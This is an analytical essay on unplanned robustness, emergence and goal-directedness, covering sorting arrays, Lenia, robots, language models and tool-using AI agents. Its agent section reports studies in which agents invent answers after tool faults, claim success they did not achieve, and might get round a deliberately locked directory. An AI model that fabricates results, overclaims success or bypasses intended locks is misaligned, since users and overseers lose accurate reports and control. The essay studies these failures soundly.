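Agents fail about half the time or more when a tool is faulty, even if another route to the answer exists. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 1,106 tasks with faulty tools, after checking that each task could still be solved. The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% and the worst, Kimi-K2.6, solved 21.2%. Kimi was among the best at coping with altered environments in a different test, so good performance under one set of disturbances may be a poor predictor of performance under another, although the two test set-ups also differ in other ways.

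Results also depended on the kind of fault. The models averaged 58% when a tool returned the right value in an unexpected format, but only 26% when their request reached the tool garbled or incomplete.

After the first failed call, the models tried the same tool again in 44% to 76% of cases and stopped at once in under 12%. Tian and colleagues classed 48.6% of failed runs as continuing to use tools heavily without recovering, and 26.7% as giving up early or returning an invalid answer. These shares depend partly on their choice to divide heavy from light use at the median.

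The agents could often work around a fault, but they had to be told it was there. In tests with five models, ten extra rounds after a failure raised accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points, while a short description of the fault raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, looked more closely at what agents do when they fail. They built 30 tasks on real files and databases, gave every task an alternative route, and ran four agents 2,100 times with one of nine faults. The right answers ranged from 18.9% of runs for Llama-3.1-8B to 67.6% for DeepSeek-V4. In about a tenth of the runs, the fault never occurred or changed nothing, so these figures slightly overstate recovery. The results for six of the faults were:

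| Fault | Right answer | Wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact | Failure reported, or no answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of the data missing, no error message | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Corrupted output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

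Timeouts show why these tests need a null model. Each retry had an even chance of working, so a script that repeated the call up to five times would get past 97% of timeouts. Getting past a timeout is therefore no evidence of problem-solving. The agents' 60% success rate isn't directly comparable with the script's 97%, because the agents also had to complete the rest of the task.

### Success that did not happen

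The most misleading fault in these tests was missing data. In one run, an agent added up the half of a table it had received and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. The agents that retried most usually ended up reporting failure, although Kaynar and colleagues had expected that agents might invent answers after many failed retries. When data came back incomplete or corrupted, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. In a separate test with the fault always at the same point, 35.2% of runs ended in a false answer when the tool returned misleading partial data, compared with 16.0% when it reported that the data was unavailable.

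The loop gives feedback, but an agent can correct only the errors that the feedback reveals. Telling agents never to invent values reduced the overall rate of false answers from 17.3% to 13.7% but had no effect when data was missing. Removing the agents' written reasoning raised the rate of false answers to 25.6% without changing the share of right answers. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) identifies the same cause. Depending on the prompt, its agents stated a value they didn't have, or made up a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, mainly when the tool's response didn't show that the call had failed.

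Agents also make false claims even when no fault has been injected. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) checked agents' claims against the actual state of the apps they were operating. Among agents that explicitly announce completion, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) documents similar behaviour that developers and evaluators reported in their own models and tests in 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on other agents' claims to users without checking them. OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours of GPT-5.6 in coding work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that models overclaim.

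In these cases the agent reports a success it hasn't achieved or checked. An agent can also complete the task by a route its designers would have ruled out. In the altered environments, a directory that can't accept new files is always a fault to overcome, but in an office somebody may have locked it on purpose. A reward that depends only on finishing the task is the same whether the agent gets around a fault or a deliberate lock.

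### Wrong instructions and ignored evidence

Sometimes the user's instructions contain an error. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) includes programming tasks that come with a plausible but mistaken explanation of a bug, so the agent has to trust its own observations over the explanation. Its designers built these tasks after seeing such explanations frequently mislead agents.

Agents often fail to act on evidence that contradicts their errors, even when it is in the text. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced how errors developed in about 94 runs. In 68 of them, something that contradicted the error appeared before any visible symptom. Agents never mentioned it in 41 of those runs, acknowledged it but carried on unchanged in 19, and acted on it in seven. When agents did change their plan, they typically chose a different next action but kept the false belief behind the problem, so the problem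 came back in another form. The study examined runs that had already gone wrong, so it doesn't show how often agents recover.

### Whether models use the ability they have

An agent that fails may lack the ability to do better, or may have it and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and measure it as

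goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if it did the task badly. A score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one task, the model was given three to five simulated blocks and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. To test how well each model could measure, Everitt and colleagues separately had it estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks it judged tallest. If random pairs average 15 cm, the simulated builder 17 cm and the model 16 cm, the model's score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5.

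In other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, either by stating the answer or by building the towers. During building, random actions replaced 20% of the model's actions, and 20% of the replies contained an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. A final task combined measuring, planning and building.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most scored below 1, the score for full use of a model's estimated ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Both scored very high on building despite the disturbances but seemed to fall slightly short when they had to measure. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without taking more. Telling a model to "really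 go for it" helped, but the model still performed far below its estimated ability.

In another test, the models had to build a tower of 15 blocks, which collapsed partway through. Models that scored higher on the main tasks were generally more likely to rebuild it, but the Gemini models did not follow this pattern.

The scores depend on the assumption that a model makes a full effort on the small tasks. A low score may also reflect a competing aim, since developers often train models to be brief. A high score needn't reflect anything like motivation, since a short program that measures every block 50 times and stacks the two tallest would score about 1.

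*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-OSS-20B, on moving through grids to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Rotating or reflecting ordinary grids did not significantly change its performance.

Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key 67% of the time, compared with about half the time expected if the key had no effect on its choice.

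### Pursuing an outcome or repeating a pattern

Two explanations fit most of these recoveries. The agent may choose each action because it leads to the intended outcome, or it may reproduce problem-solving patterns, such as retrying a call or fetching a key, that are common in its training text and that reward has made more frequent. Both explanations predict that agents will recover from familiar faults, so we can't distinguish between them by counting such recoveries.

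The predictions differ when a familiar pattern no longer serves the outcome. The useless key is a small test, and its result is mixed. The model usually left the key alone when the door was gone, as an agent pursuing the goal should, but the key still attracted it. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) tests models with unfamiliar tools. It removes the meaningful names and descriptions that normally show what each tool does, and changes how tools behave during a session. Even leading models often struggled to adapt, and they searched exhaustively when their own notes already pointed to the next step. This favours the learned-pattern explanation, although an agent that pursued the outcome but reasoned poorly might do the same.

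Psychologists separate habits from goal-directed actions by making the outcome worthless and seeing whether the behaviour stops. An experimenter could do this with an agent that is writing a report from two files. Partway through, the user says that the second file is no longer needed, and then the tool for reading it fails. An agent working towards the report would ignore the failure, while one following a repair pattern would tend to retry the call or look for another copy. In a control run, the same tool would fail while the file was still needed. The test would have to use unusual tasks and faults, because the training text also contains many examples of people dropping work that is no longer needed.

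## What the cases have in common, and in what sense they are emergent

The seven cases range from a 42-line sorting program to commercial AI agents. The table compares one main experiment from each:

| Case | What people specified or rewarded | What experimenters disturbed | Measured success | Best present explanation | Does the result of an action guide the next? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
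| Ordinary programs | A correct output | One value, once, by adding one to a number or swapping true and false | 68% of runs fully correct | Later steps discard the error or redo the work | In some programs |
| Sorting arrays | Local rules for swapping | One cell, which could no longer move | 1 to 2 errors in 100 cells | Cells sort each side of the broken cell, or swap across it | Yes, between the cells that swap |
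| Lenia patterns | An update rule, and patterns that hold together and move | What cells can sense, by hiding regions | Three of four patterns turn away, one dies | The dynamics restore shape but not heading | Yes, turning away weakens the disturbance |
| Hopping robot | Limbs that fall into step | The surroundings, with water in place of the floor | Limbs alternate, 181 ± 8° apart | Body and surroundings couple the limbs | Yes, through the body's movement |
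| Language model with a part removed | The right next token | One attention head | Later parts make up for some of the loss | They oppose the head less, and normalisation rescales the rest | Yes, within the calculation of one token |
| Steered language model | Likely text and useful answers | Every token, by a push towards another subject | 3.8% of responses restart and improve | A learned habit of correcting off-topic text | Yes, the model reads its own text |
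| AI agents | Finished tasks | An assumption behind the usual method | 24% to 75% of runs, depending on the model | Learned problem-solving patterns, perhaps with pursuit of the outcome | Yes, through the results from tools |

The success rates can't be ranked, because adding one to a number is a much milder disturbance than pushing a model off its subject at every token. The last column doesn't separate the cases well either, because nearly all of them use some kind of feedback, including the ones that seldom recover.

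### Seven mechanisms

The mechanisms are easier to tell apart by how they fail than by how they succeed.

Sometimes the system carries on exactly as before. A later step may *discard the error*, as the division by four did in the short loop, but it cannot remove an error that occurs afterwards. Or the system may have *duplicated capacity*, so that another part can do the same job. In the bubble-sort array, for example, either of two neighbouring cells can start a swap. This fails when the disturbance affects both copies, as it does when two frozen cells end up side by side.

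Other systems respond to the disturbance by following a rule that never changes. If every step lowers some quantity, such as the marble's energy or the number of inversions, that *steadily falling quantity* explains both why the system recovers without a plan and why it gets stuck when no available step lowers the quantity further. *Fixed opposition* explains much of the apparent repair in language models. A later component counteracts an earlier one, so removing the earlier one also removes the counteraction. In the intact model, the same opposition lowers the score of the right answer.

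A disturbance can also change what the system does next. A Lenia pattern's heading is a *free direction*, meaning that nothing restores it, so a hidden region can turn the pattern permanently, which may save it. In the hopping robot, *physical coupling* through the floor or the water determines how the limbs move relative to each other, and they fall out of step when the robot touches nothing.

The last is *search guided by results*, in which the system tries something, checks the result and tries again. The homeostat, the root finder and the agents do this, as does a steered model when it restarts an answer. Search can find an arrangement or route that the system wasn't already using, but it depends on the check, so an agent that receives half a table without an error message stops searching too soon.

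### Emergence as surprise

Zhang and colleagues call the array's delayed gratification emergent because none of the algorithms explicitly codes for it. This is a very weak criterion, since the average number of swaps isn't explicitly coded either and would also count as emergent.

A stricter test comes from Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, who proposed it in 1999 because they thought researchers were using the word too freely. They modelled it on Turing's test for machine intelligence, which also relies on a person's judgement. It has three conditions:

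1. *Design.* Someone built the system by describing local interactions between its parts.
2. *Observation.* An observer who fully knows the design describes the behaviour of the whole in different terms.
3. *Surprise.* The link between the two descriptions isn't obvious to that observer.

Simulated birds that follow three steering rules will part around an obstacle and join up again. Ronald and colleagues say this was a clear case of emergence when it appeared in 1987 but arguably no longer qualifies, because computer animators now use the technique so widely. A robot that follows walls never qualified, because anyone who knows that it seeks walls and avoids obstacles can work out what it will do.

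The sorting array can go through the same change in an afternoon. An observer who knows every line of the bubble rule may still be surprised that a rule which only corrects mistakes can make the array less sorted, so at first the array passes the test. It fails once the observer learns that every swap removes exactly one inversion, because the dips in sortedness are then no longer surprising.

The code and the runs are the same before and after, and only the observer has changed. Like unfamiliarity, emergence in this sense is therefore a relation between the array and an observer rather than a property of the array alone. Ronald and colleagues accept this and say that the diagnosis depends on how sophisticated the observer is.

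They also ask how much effort it takes to connect the two descriptions, which depends partly on the system. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, imagine an engineer who uses simulated evolution to produce a rubbish-collecting robot. The robot works, but the engineer can't fully explain why, and is surprised again each time the question comes up. They say the same of neural networks that recognise patterns, since even someone who knows all the weights can't fully explain how the network classifies an input it has never seen. On this view, language models should count as emergent for a long time, whereas bubble sort stops counting as emergent after one paragraph of explanation.

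### Emergence as the need to simulate

Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, removes the observer from the definition of emergence. A behaviour is weakly emergent if it can be derived only by simulation, which means applying the system's rules step by step. Predicting twice as far ahead therefore takes about twice as much computation.

In the Game of Life, a lone glider on an empty grid repeats its four-step cycle forever, so nobody needs to simulate it to predict its behaviour. The R pentomino, another five-cell pattern, grows and throws off gliders in a way nobody knows how to predict without running it. It settles down after 1,103 steps. According to Bedau, even a being with unlimited powers of calculation would have to go through the steps, though it would do so faster. Bedau also allows for looser versions of emergence, including cases where the only shortcut is too long for a human to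 grasp.

The inversion argument shows, without running the sort, that an unbroken bubble-sort array must end up sorted, and a short calculation gives an average of 1.90 errors with one immovable cell. By Bedau's definition, these facts were therefore never weakly emergent, even when nobody knew the argument, although by the surprise test they were emergent until they were explained.

Most claims of weak emergence are therefore provisional, since finding a way to derive the behavior without simulation would show that the claim had always been false. Bedau concedes that he knows of no proof that the R pentomino's growth can be derived only by simulation, and relies on the empirical evidence instead.

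The definition is also very broad. Bedau calls weak emergence the rule rather than the exception in complex systems, and allows that a knife's ability to slice bread may qualify. The definition covers failures as well as recoveries. As far as anyone knows, we need a simulation to find out that the S1s pattern dies at a hidden region or that O2u turns away. When we call a behaviour weakly emergent, we are therefore describing how we have to learn about it, not whether the system is robust.

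### Emergence as a simpler description

Berenstain argues in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that weak emergence requires more than the need for a simulation, because the states of the whole must also be compressible, meaning that a shorter description can capture them.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) make a similar demand in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. For them, the minimum sign of emergence is a simpler, higher-level description that still predicts what the system will do. They don't require surprise or a sudden change. Their example is fluid dynamics, which predicts a flow from quantities such as pressure and total mass, without following any molecule.

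The inversion count is a description of this kind. It replaces the order of 100 cells with one number, which is exactly how many swaps an unbroken bubble-sort array still needs. Discovering this ended the surprise and showed that no simulation was necessary, but it also supplied the description that this account of emergence requires.

Krakauer and colleagues treat the simpler description as necessary but not sufficient for emergence. They point out that every engineered system has to ignore irrelevant detail, yet people rarely call such systems emergent, because somebody designed or trained them to behave as they do. They contrast these systems with quartz, whose piezoelectric properties come from the way its atoms interact and were never anyone's target. Sorting is a weak candidate for emergence because it is the target of a sorting algorithm, but the way an array settles around a broken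 cell is a better one.

This account also helps explain robustness. If a few high-level quantities determine everything that matters later, a disturbance that leaves those quantities unchanged can do no lasting harm. In the short loop, for example, only the result of the division matters. A system needs one of the other mechanisms to withstand disturbances that change the important quantities.

Krakauer and colleagues say that a language model's outward behaviour isn't enough to show that an ability is emergent. Training adjusts every component individually on a vast amount of human text, so the data may in effect have programmed the ability in. Calling an ability emergent because nobody trained for it assumes that it is new and doesn't rely on memorised examples, which they say nobody has conclusively verified. The objection applies to the steered model, whose training text may have included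 plenty of corrections. Krakauer and colleagues would want to find simpler variables inside the network. One candidate is the internal picture of the board that a model seemed to form when it was trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. But another study described that picture as a large collection of rules of thumb, which would make it much less of a simplification.

Applied to all seven cases, the three accounts give these results:

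| Case | Still surprising once explained? | Needs simulation? | Simpler description that predicts? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary programs | Not the short loop | Not the loop, but probably the larger programs | Yes for the loop |
| Sorting arrays | Not the dips in bubble sort, but perhaps the clustering | Not bubble sort's errors, but probably the clustering | Yes for bubble sort, none known for the clustering |
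| Lenia patterns | Yes, nobody knows why only some rules link damage to heading | Probably | On an open grid, but not yet near a hidden region |
| Hopping robot | No, if the two-oscillator model fits | No, if the model fits | Yes, if the model fits |
| Language model with a part removed | Less than it was | Probably | Partly, with two numbers for each component studied |
| Steered language model | Yes | Probably | None known |
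| AI agents | Less and less, as developers train for recovery | Probably | None known |

The hopping robot's swimming gait is perhaps the best example of emergence under the last account. The builders included nothing to make the limbs alternate, and if the model fits, the gait can be described by one number, the phase difference between the limbs, instead of all the kinks and air pressures in the tubes. However, nobody has fitted the equation to the robot, and the observed gait is the only evidence that water reverses the coupling.

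Among the language models, the ablation case comes closest. The straight-line formula describes variables inside the network, as Krakauer and colleagues require, and it predicted most of the variation at doses the researchers hadn't used to fit it. But it covers a few dozen components and mostly one task. For a Lenia pattern on an open grid, position, heading and speed are enough to predict its path, but a hidden region changes the heading, and no simple rule yet gives the size of the turn.

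### Which cases people report

None of these accounts includes an estimate of how common unplanned robustness is, and the published cases are a poor guide because a system that recovers makes a better paper than one that breaks. Suppose researchers try 1,000 combinations of system and disturbance, and the system recovers in 50. If they publish every recovery but only one failure in 20, the literature will contain 50 recoveries and about 48 failures. A reader would think systems recover about half the time, when the true rate is 5%.

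Danglot and colleagues, for example, guarded against this by counting every disturbed run, including those that crashed, so 68% is a fair figure for their ten programs and inputs. But they included only programs whose output they could check completely, and they changed integers by the smallest possible amount, so it isn't a figure for software in general.

Selection can also happen before an experiment starts. The Lenia experiments used patterns that were already stable. The study that altered the agents' environments included a task only if GPT-5.5 had solved the altered version at least once. Both choices are reasonable, because a pattern that falls apart by itself can't show avoidance and an impossible task tests nothing, but they raise the success rate. The term "resistance" in the steering study can also mislead, because it describes fewer than one response in 25, even in the model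 that showed it most.

Ronald and colleagues note that anyone who defines emergence as a departure from expectation should write the expectations down beforehand. The same habit would help in tests of robustness, where an experimenter could list the disturbances before trying any of them and then publish the result for each one.

### Why tuned systems are often fragile

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that unplanned robustness is typical. Carlson and Doyle argue in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* that systems tuned for high performance under expected hazards become extremely sensitive to design flaws and unexpected hazards.

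Their model is a forest on a grid. A spark lands somewhere and burns every tree connected to the one it hits, and the yield is the average density of trees left standing. If trees grow at random, the yield rises with the number of trees only up to a critical density. Beyond that, most trees are connected, and a single spark can destroy them all. A designer can plant far more densely by leaving gaps as firebreaks, mostly where sparks are common. On a 32 × 32 grid, this design gave yields above 90%.

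A simpler forest shows the cost. Take a long strip with room for ten firebreaks, where 99% of sparks land in the left half. The best plan is to cut the left half into ten patches, each 5% of the forest, and leave the right half whole. Ignoring the space that the firebreaks take up, the average loss to a fire is

0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 50% = 5.45%

Eleven equal patches would lose 9.1%, so the tuning reduces losses. But if the climate changes and sparks land evenly, the tuned forest loses 27.5% on average, while the forest with equal patches still loses 9.1%. A mistake in the design can do just as much damage. In Carlson and Doyle's model, one tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through, whereas small changes to a random forest have little effect.

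Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a version of the model exactly. In two dimensions, the best plan makes patches four times as large where sparks are eight times as rare, so the least protected places are those where the designer expects the fewest sparks. They also found that giving extra weight to avoiding huge fires lowered the average yield only from 0.904 to 0.888, even in the most cautious version they report. They conjecture that such a design would also cope better with faulty firebreaks and shifted sparks, because its largest patches are smaller. If they are right, fragility comes from pursuing the last few percent of performance rather than from good design in general.

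Ghasemi (2026) applies the idea to energy networks, where designing for a wider range of disturbances usually lowers performance and nobody can list every disturbance in advance. Ghasemi therefore recommends networks that can keep adapting after they are built.

The cases fit the theory only in part. Quicksort saves time by leaving out the repeated comparisons that let bubble sort repair itself, which makes it less robust. The Lenia patterns from the search with obstacles also coped badly with strong noise. Yet the same patterns did better than the others when obstacles moved or when the experimenters shrank them, although the search had included neither change. Perhaps tuning helps against a new disturbance only if that disturbance does the same kind of damage as the expected ones.

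Carlson and Doyle suggest replacing a system's carefully arranged parts with random ones to see how much of its robustness depends on tuning. The Lenia study made roughly this comparison. Its results with random patterns suggest that robustness to fixed obstacles arises without tuning, whereas robustness to moving ones mostly requires it.

The comparison is harder with a language model, because a network with random weights answers nothing correctly. A rough substitute would be to remove the same components from versions of one model saved at different points in training. If tuning makes the model fragile as it does the forest, the model should tolerate these removals less well as its accuracy improves.

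## Whether recovery shows that a system has a goal

Knowing how a system recovers doesn't settle whether it has a goal. A marble and a homing torpedo can both end up in the expected place after a disturbance, yet most people would say that only the torpedo has a goal. Since the 1940s, philosophers and engineers have tried to identify the difference, at first by looking only at behaviour.

### From feedback to persistence and plasticity

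During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purpose in terms of systems that reduce the gap between the current state and a goal.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to some final condition. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in this sense, but a clock is not, because it runs towards no final condition. They argued that purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some time, and they called it teleological if those signals keep correcting the error during the action. They used the word "teleology" without the old idea that a future event causes an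 earlier one. Their account also allowed for failure, since a machine that overshoots its target may swing more and more widely until it misses.

Their scheme excludes the marble because its energy comes from the flick, not because it lacks a goal. They counted behaviour as active only if the object itself supplies the energy.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel analysed goal-directed systems by two signs. *Persistence* means the system returns to pursuing an outcome after a disturbance, and *plasticity* means it can reach the outcome by different routes. The marble seems to have both, because it returns from a flick in any direction and takes a different path each time. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* notes a similar resemblance between the search for stability in mechanics and biological arguments about persistence.

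Nagel replied that the controlling variables must be independent, so that at any moment, each could take any value within limits, whatever the values of the others. The thermostat meets this condition, since a jammed lever can leave the flame high in a hot room. The marble in the bowl doesn't, because its position alone determines the pull towards the centre.

The marble's position and velocity are independent variables, so the condition excludes the marble only if it requires independence between the deviation and the influence that corrects it. The thermostat meets this version of the condition. The bubble-sort array does too, because a faulty comparison can leave two neighbours in the wrong order without causing a swap.

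### Goals that do not exist or are never reached

A system can receive a signal from its goal only if the goal exists. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to find a file that somebody deleted last week. The agent opens folders and tries other names. Its search is just as purposeful as a search for a file that is still there, but it can't receive a signal from a deleted file. Elsewhere in their paper, Rosenblueth and colleagues measure the error against a final state "interpreted as the purpose". That state doesn't have to exist, but somebody has to interpret it as the purpose.

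Treating a system's goal as its attractor, the state it settles into, removes the need for an interpreter, but it is a problem when the system always falls short. When it is −10 degrees outside, the regulated room settles at 19 degrees, so its attractor is 19, although its owner would say that its goal is 20.

Watching the room in other weather doesn't settle the matter. Take as one unit the amount by which each degree of cooling reduces the room's heat loss, and write T for the room's temperature. The heater's output is then

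20 + 9 × (20 − T) = 9 × (22.2 − T)

A heater with a target of 20 degrees and a basic output of 20 units behaves identically to one with a target of 22.2 degrees and no basic output, so someone would have to open the machine to find out which target it contains.

### What the present accounts require

Levin treats goal-seeking as a matter of degree. In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) build on Fields and Levin's proposal that minds, cells and machines share a competence at navigating a space of possible states. The space can be physical, or it can consist of patterns of gene activity or possible body shapes. Chis-Ciure and Levin argue that people easily notice intelligence in medium-sized objects moving at medium speeds but overlook it elsewhere.

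The best evidence for this view comes from flatworms, which regrow a head when cut. After researchers altered the pattern of voltages across the worms' tissues, the worms still looked normal, with one head. But when cut, they grew back with two heads, and did so again after later cuts. The voltage pattern seems to store a target that differs from the present body, much as a thermostat can be set to a temperature the room hasn't reached. Changing a stored target and getting a different outcome is stronger evidence of a goal than recovery alone.

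Critics object that Levin and others stretch words such as "memory" and "decision", because thought in the ordinary sense requires representations that can be false. Chis-Ciure and Levin answer that growing tissue also makes errors about its stored patterns. They regard any such description as relative to an observer, and judge it by whether it leads to discoveries and new ways of controlling the system.

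Heylighen treats a goal as an attractor, so his account relies more on mathematics than on interpretation. Several traditional signs of goal-directedness then follow from the attractor's basin, including persistence, plasticity and the convergence of many starting points on one end state. He restricts the account to systems far from thermodynamic equilibrium to exclude cases like a ball returning to the bottom of a bowl, which doesn't match our intuitive idea of pursuing a goal.

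In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool and colleagues object that the energy condition could exclude systems with rich behaviour because they use energy in an unusual way or, like Lenia, have no energy variable at all. Counting the computer's electricity would not separate Lenia from a simulated marble, because simulating either one uses electricity. They suggest a scale based on the shape of the basin and the free directions within the attractor, which would include both the ball and the Lenia patterns. The energy condition also lets in a candle flame, which burns fuel constantly and regains its shape after a draught.

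On organisational accounts, whether a system has a goal depends on where its standard of success comes from, and this excludes the flame. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, argue that returning to an attractor is too weak a condition, because flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all do it. A cell dies if the enzymes and membranes it makes fail, whereas a thermostat is not harmed when it fails to heat a room. This difference explains why some outcomes are failures for the system itself and not only for its owner, which the attractor account does not explain.

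Of the seven cases, a Lenia pattern comes closest to having a goal on the organisational view, because its own activity maintains it and it can die. But it doesn't produce the update rule it depends on. The main difficulty for this view is that living things also pursue goals that work against their survival, as when a honeybee dies after stinging. Defenders can reply that such goals still belong to a being that maintains itself, but the link between the goal and self-maintenance is then much looser.

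The philosopher Daniel Dennett starts from prediction instead. We can predict a system from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as having beliefs and desires, which he calls the *intentional stance*. The stance is justified when it is useful. If we know that Romeo wants to reach Juliet, we can predict that he will get past the wall, even if we know nothing about his muscles or whether he will find a ladder. Treating the marble as having the goal of reaching the bottom adds nothing to what physics already predicts, and it gives the wrong prediction when a card stands in the way.

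Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further. On the definition they adopt, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that each condition depends on a prior choice:

- *Boundary.* A stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings.
- *Source of action.* The answer depends on which causes the observer includes in the model.
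- *Goal.* An observer can describe a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees as having that goal, or a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill.
- *Adaptation.* A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs can count as adaptive or as unchanging.

Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency needs a frame of reference, as a measurement of speed does. Their argument that the choices need to be stated is persuasive, and the heater with two possible targets supports it. But physicists have formulas for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nothing similar exists for agency. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither a rigorous definition of a frame nor a formal proof. Some frames may also be better than others because they predict much better.

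### Changing what an action does

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would change their way of acting if their actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It goes the way it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right finds it with probability

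0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped 75% of the time, choosing to go right would succeed only 30% of the time. A mouse that was trying to get the cheese, and knew about the change, would choose to go left. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

The thermostat fails this test because, if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the replacement, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count the process that trains a network as an agent because it would have produced a different network in a different environment, but they generally don't count the finished network as one. In their view, simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness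 from the process that created them.

Ashby's homeostat shows that a simple machine can pass a test for having a goal by itself. When the operator reversed its wiring, it searched for a new setting. This search was a small version of the work that a thermostat's designer does for the thermostat.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They suppose that a system is pursuing a particular goal with some degree of success, and otherwise assume as little as possible about its choices. They then adjust the degree of success to fit the observed behaviour and compare the predictions with random guessing:

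score = average ln(probability under the goal) − average ln(probability under random choice)

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting goal model also predicts the cheese with 80% probability, so its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

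The score is zero if the system's choices can't affect the outcome, and it falls as the goal becomes easier to reach. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a simulated grid, success provided less evidence of deliberate pursuit. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure shows only that the result is unlikely to be an accident.

We can also treat the direction in which the marble rolls as its choice and ask whether it gets closer to the bottom of the bowl. When released from rest on the left or the right, it always does, so it scores 0.69, more than the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation assumes that the direction is a choice, and a high score can't justify that assumption.

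MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends heavily on which variables one measures. If the goal can be defined freely enough, any system that follows a fixed rule gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. They therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

### Comparing a system with blind search

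Chis-Ciure and Levin measure competence by how much a system saves over a random search:

K = log₁₀(average cost of blind search / average cost of the system's search)

A system with K = 0 does no better than chance, and each additional point means it is ten times more efficient. An amoeba following a chemical trail covers 100 micrometres in about 100 seconds. Random crawling would take an estimated 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, so the amoeba's K is 2.2 to 2.3.

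For flatworms that regrow heads able to tolerate a toxic barium solution, they estimate K at about 21. They suppose the worm must find the right combination of ten genes out of 2,700, from 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible combinations. They call this estimate conservative, but it assumes only one combination works. If a billion combinations worked, K would fall to about 12.

The array 3 4 1 2 shows how much depends on the blind search. Suppose that the blind searcher puts all four numbers in a random order each time. There are 24 possible orders, so it takes 24 shuffles on average to hit the sorted one. Bubble sort needs 4 swaps, which gives

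K = log₁₀(24/4) = log₁₀ 6 ≈ 0.78

However, Chis-Ciure and Levin require both searches to use the same moves and count each move the same way, and shuffling the whole array is a different move from swapping two neighbours. A blind searcher that swaps a random pair of neighbours each time needs about 44 swaps on average from this starting order, so K is log₁₀(44/4), or about 1.04.

A bigger problem is that, in sorting, K mainly reflects the length of the list. A hundred different numbers have about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders, and a blind search needs at least roughly that many swaps on average. Bubble sort needs 2,475, so its K is over 154, against 21 for the flatworm. Chis-Ciure and Levin write that K automatically allows for the difficulty of the task because both blind search and the system's own search take more work in a larger space, but in sorting the work of blind search grows much faster.

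The marble can also score well. If we divide its path from the rim to the bottom into ten steps and ignore overshooting, a marble that steps randomly inwards or outwards, turning back at the rim, needs 10² = 100 steps on average. The real marble needs 10, so K is 1. If we divide the same path into 1,000 steps, K is 3, which is higher than the amoeba's.

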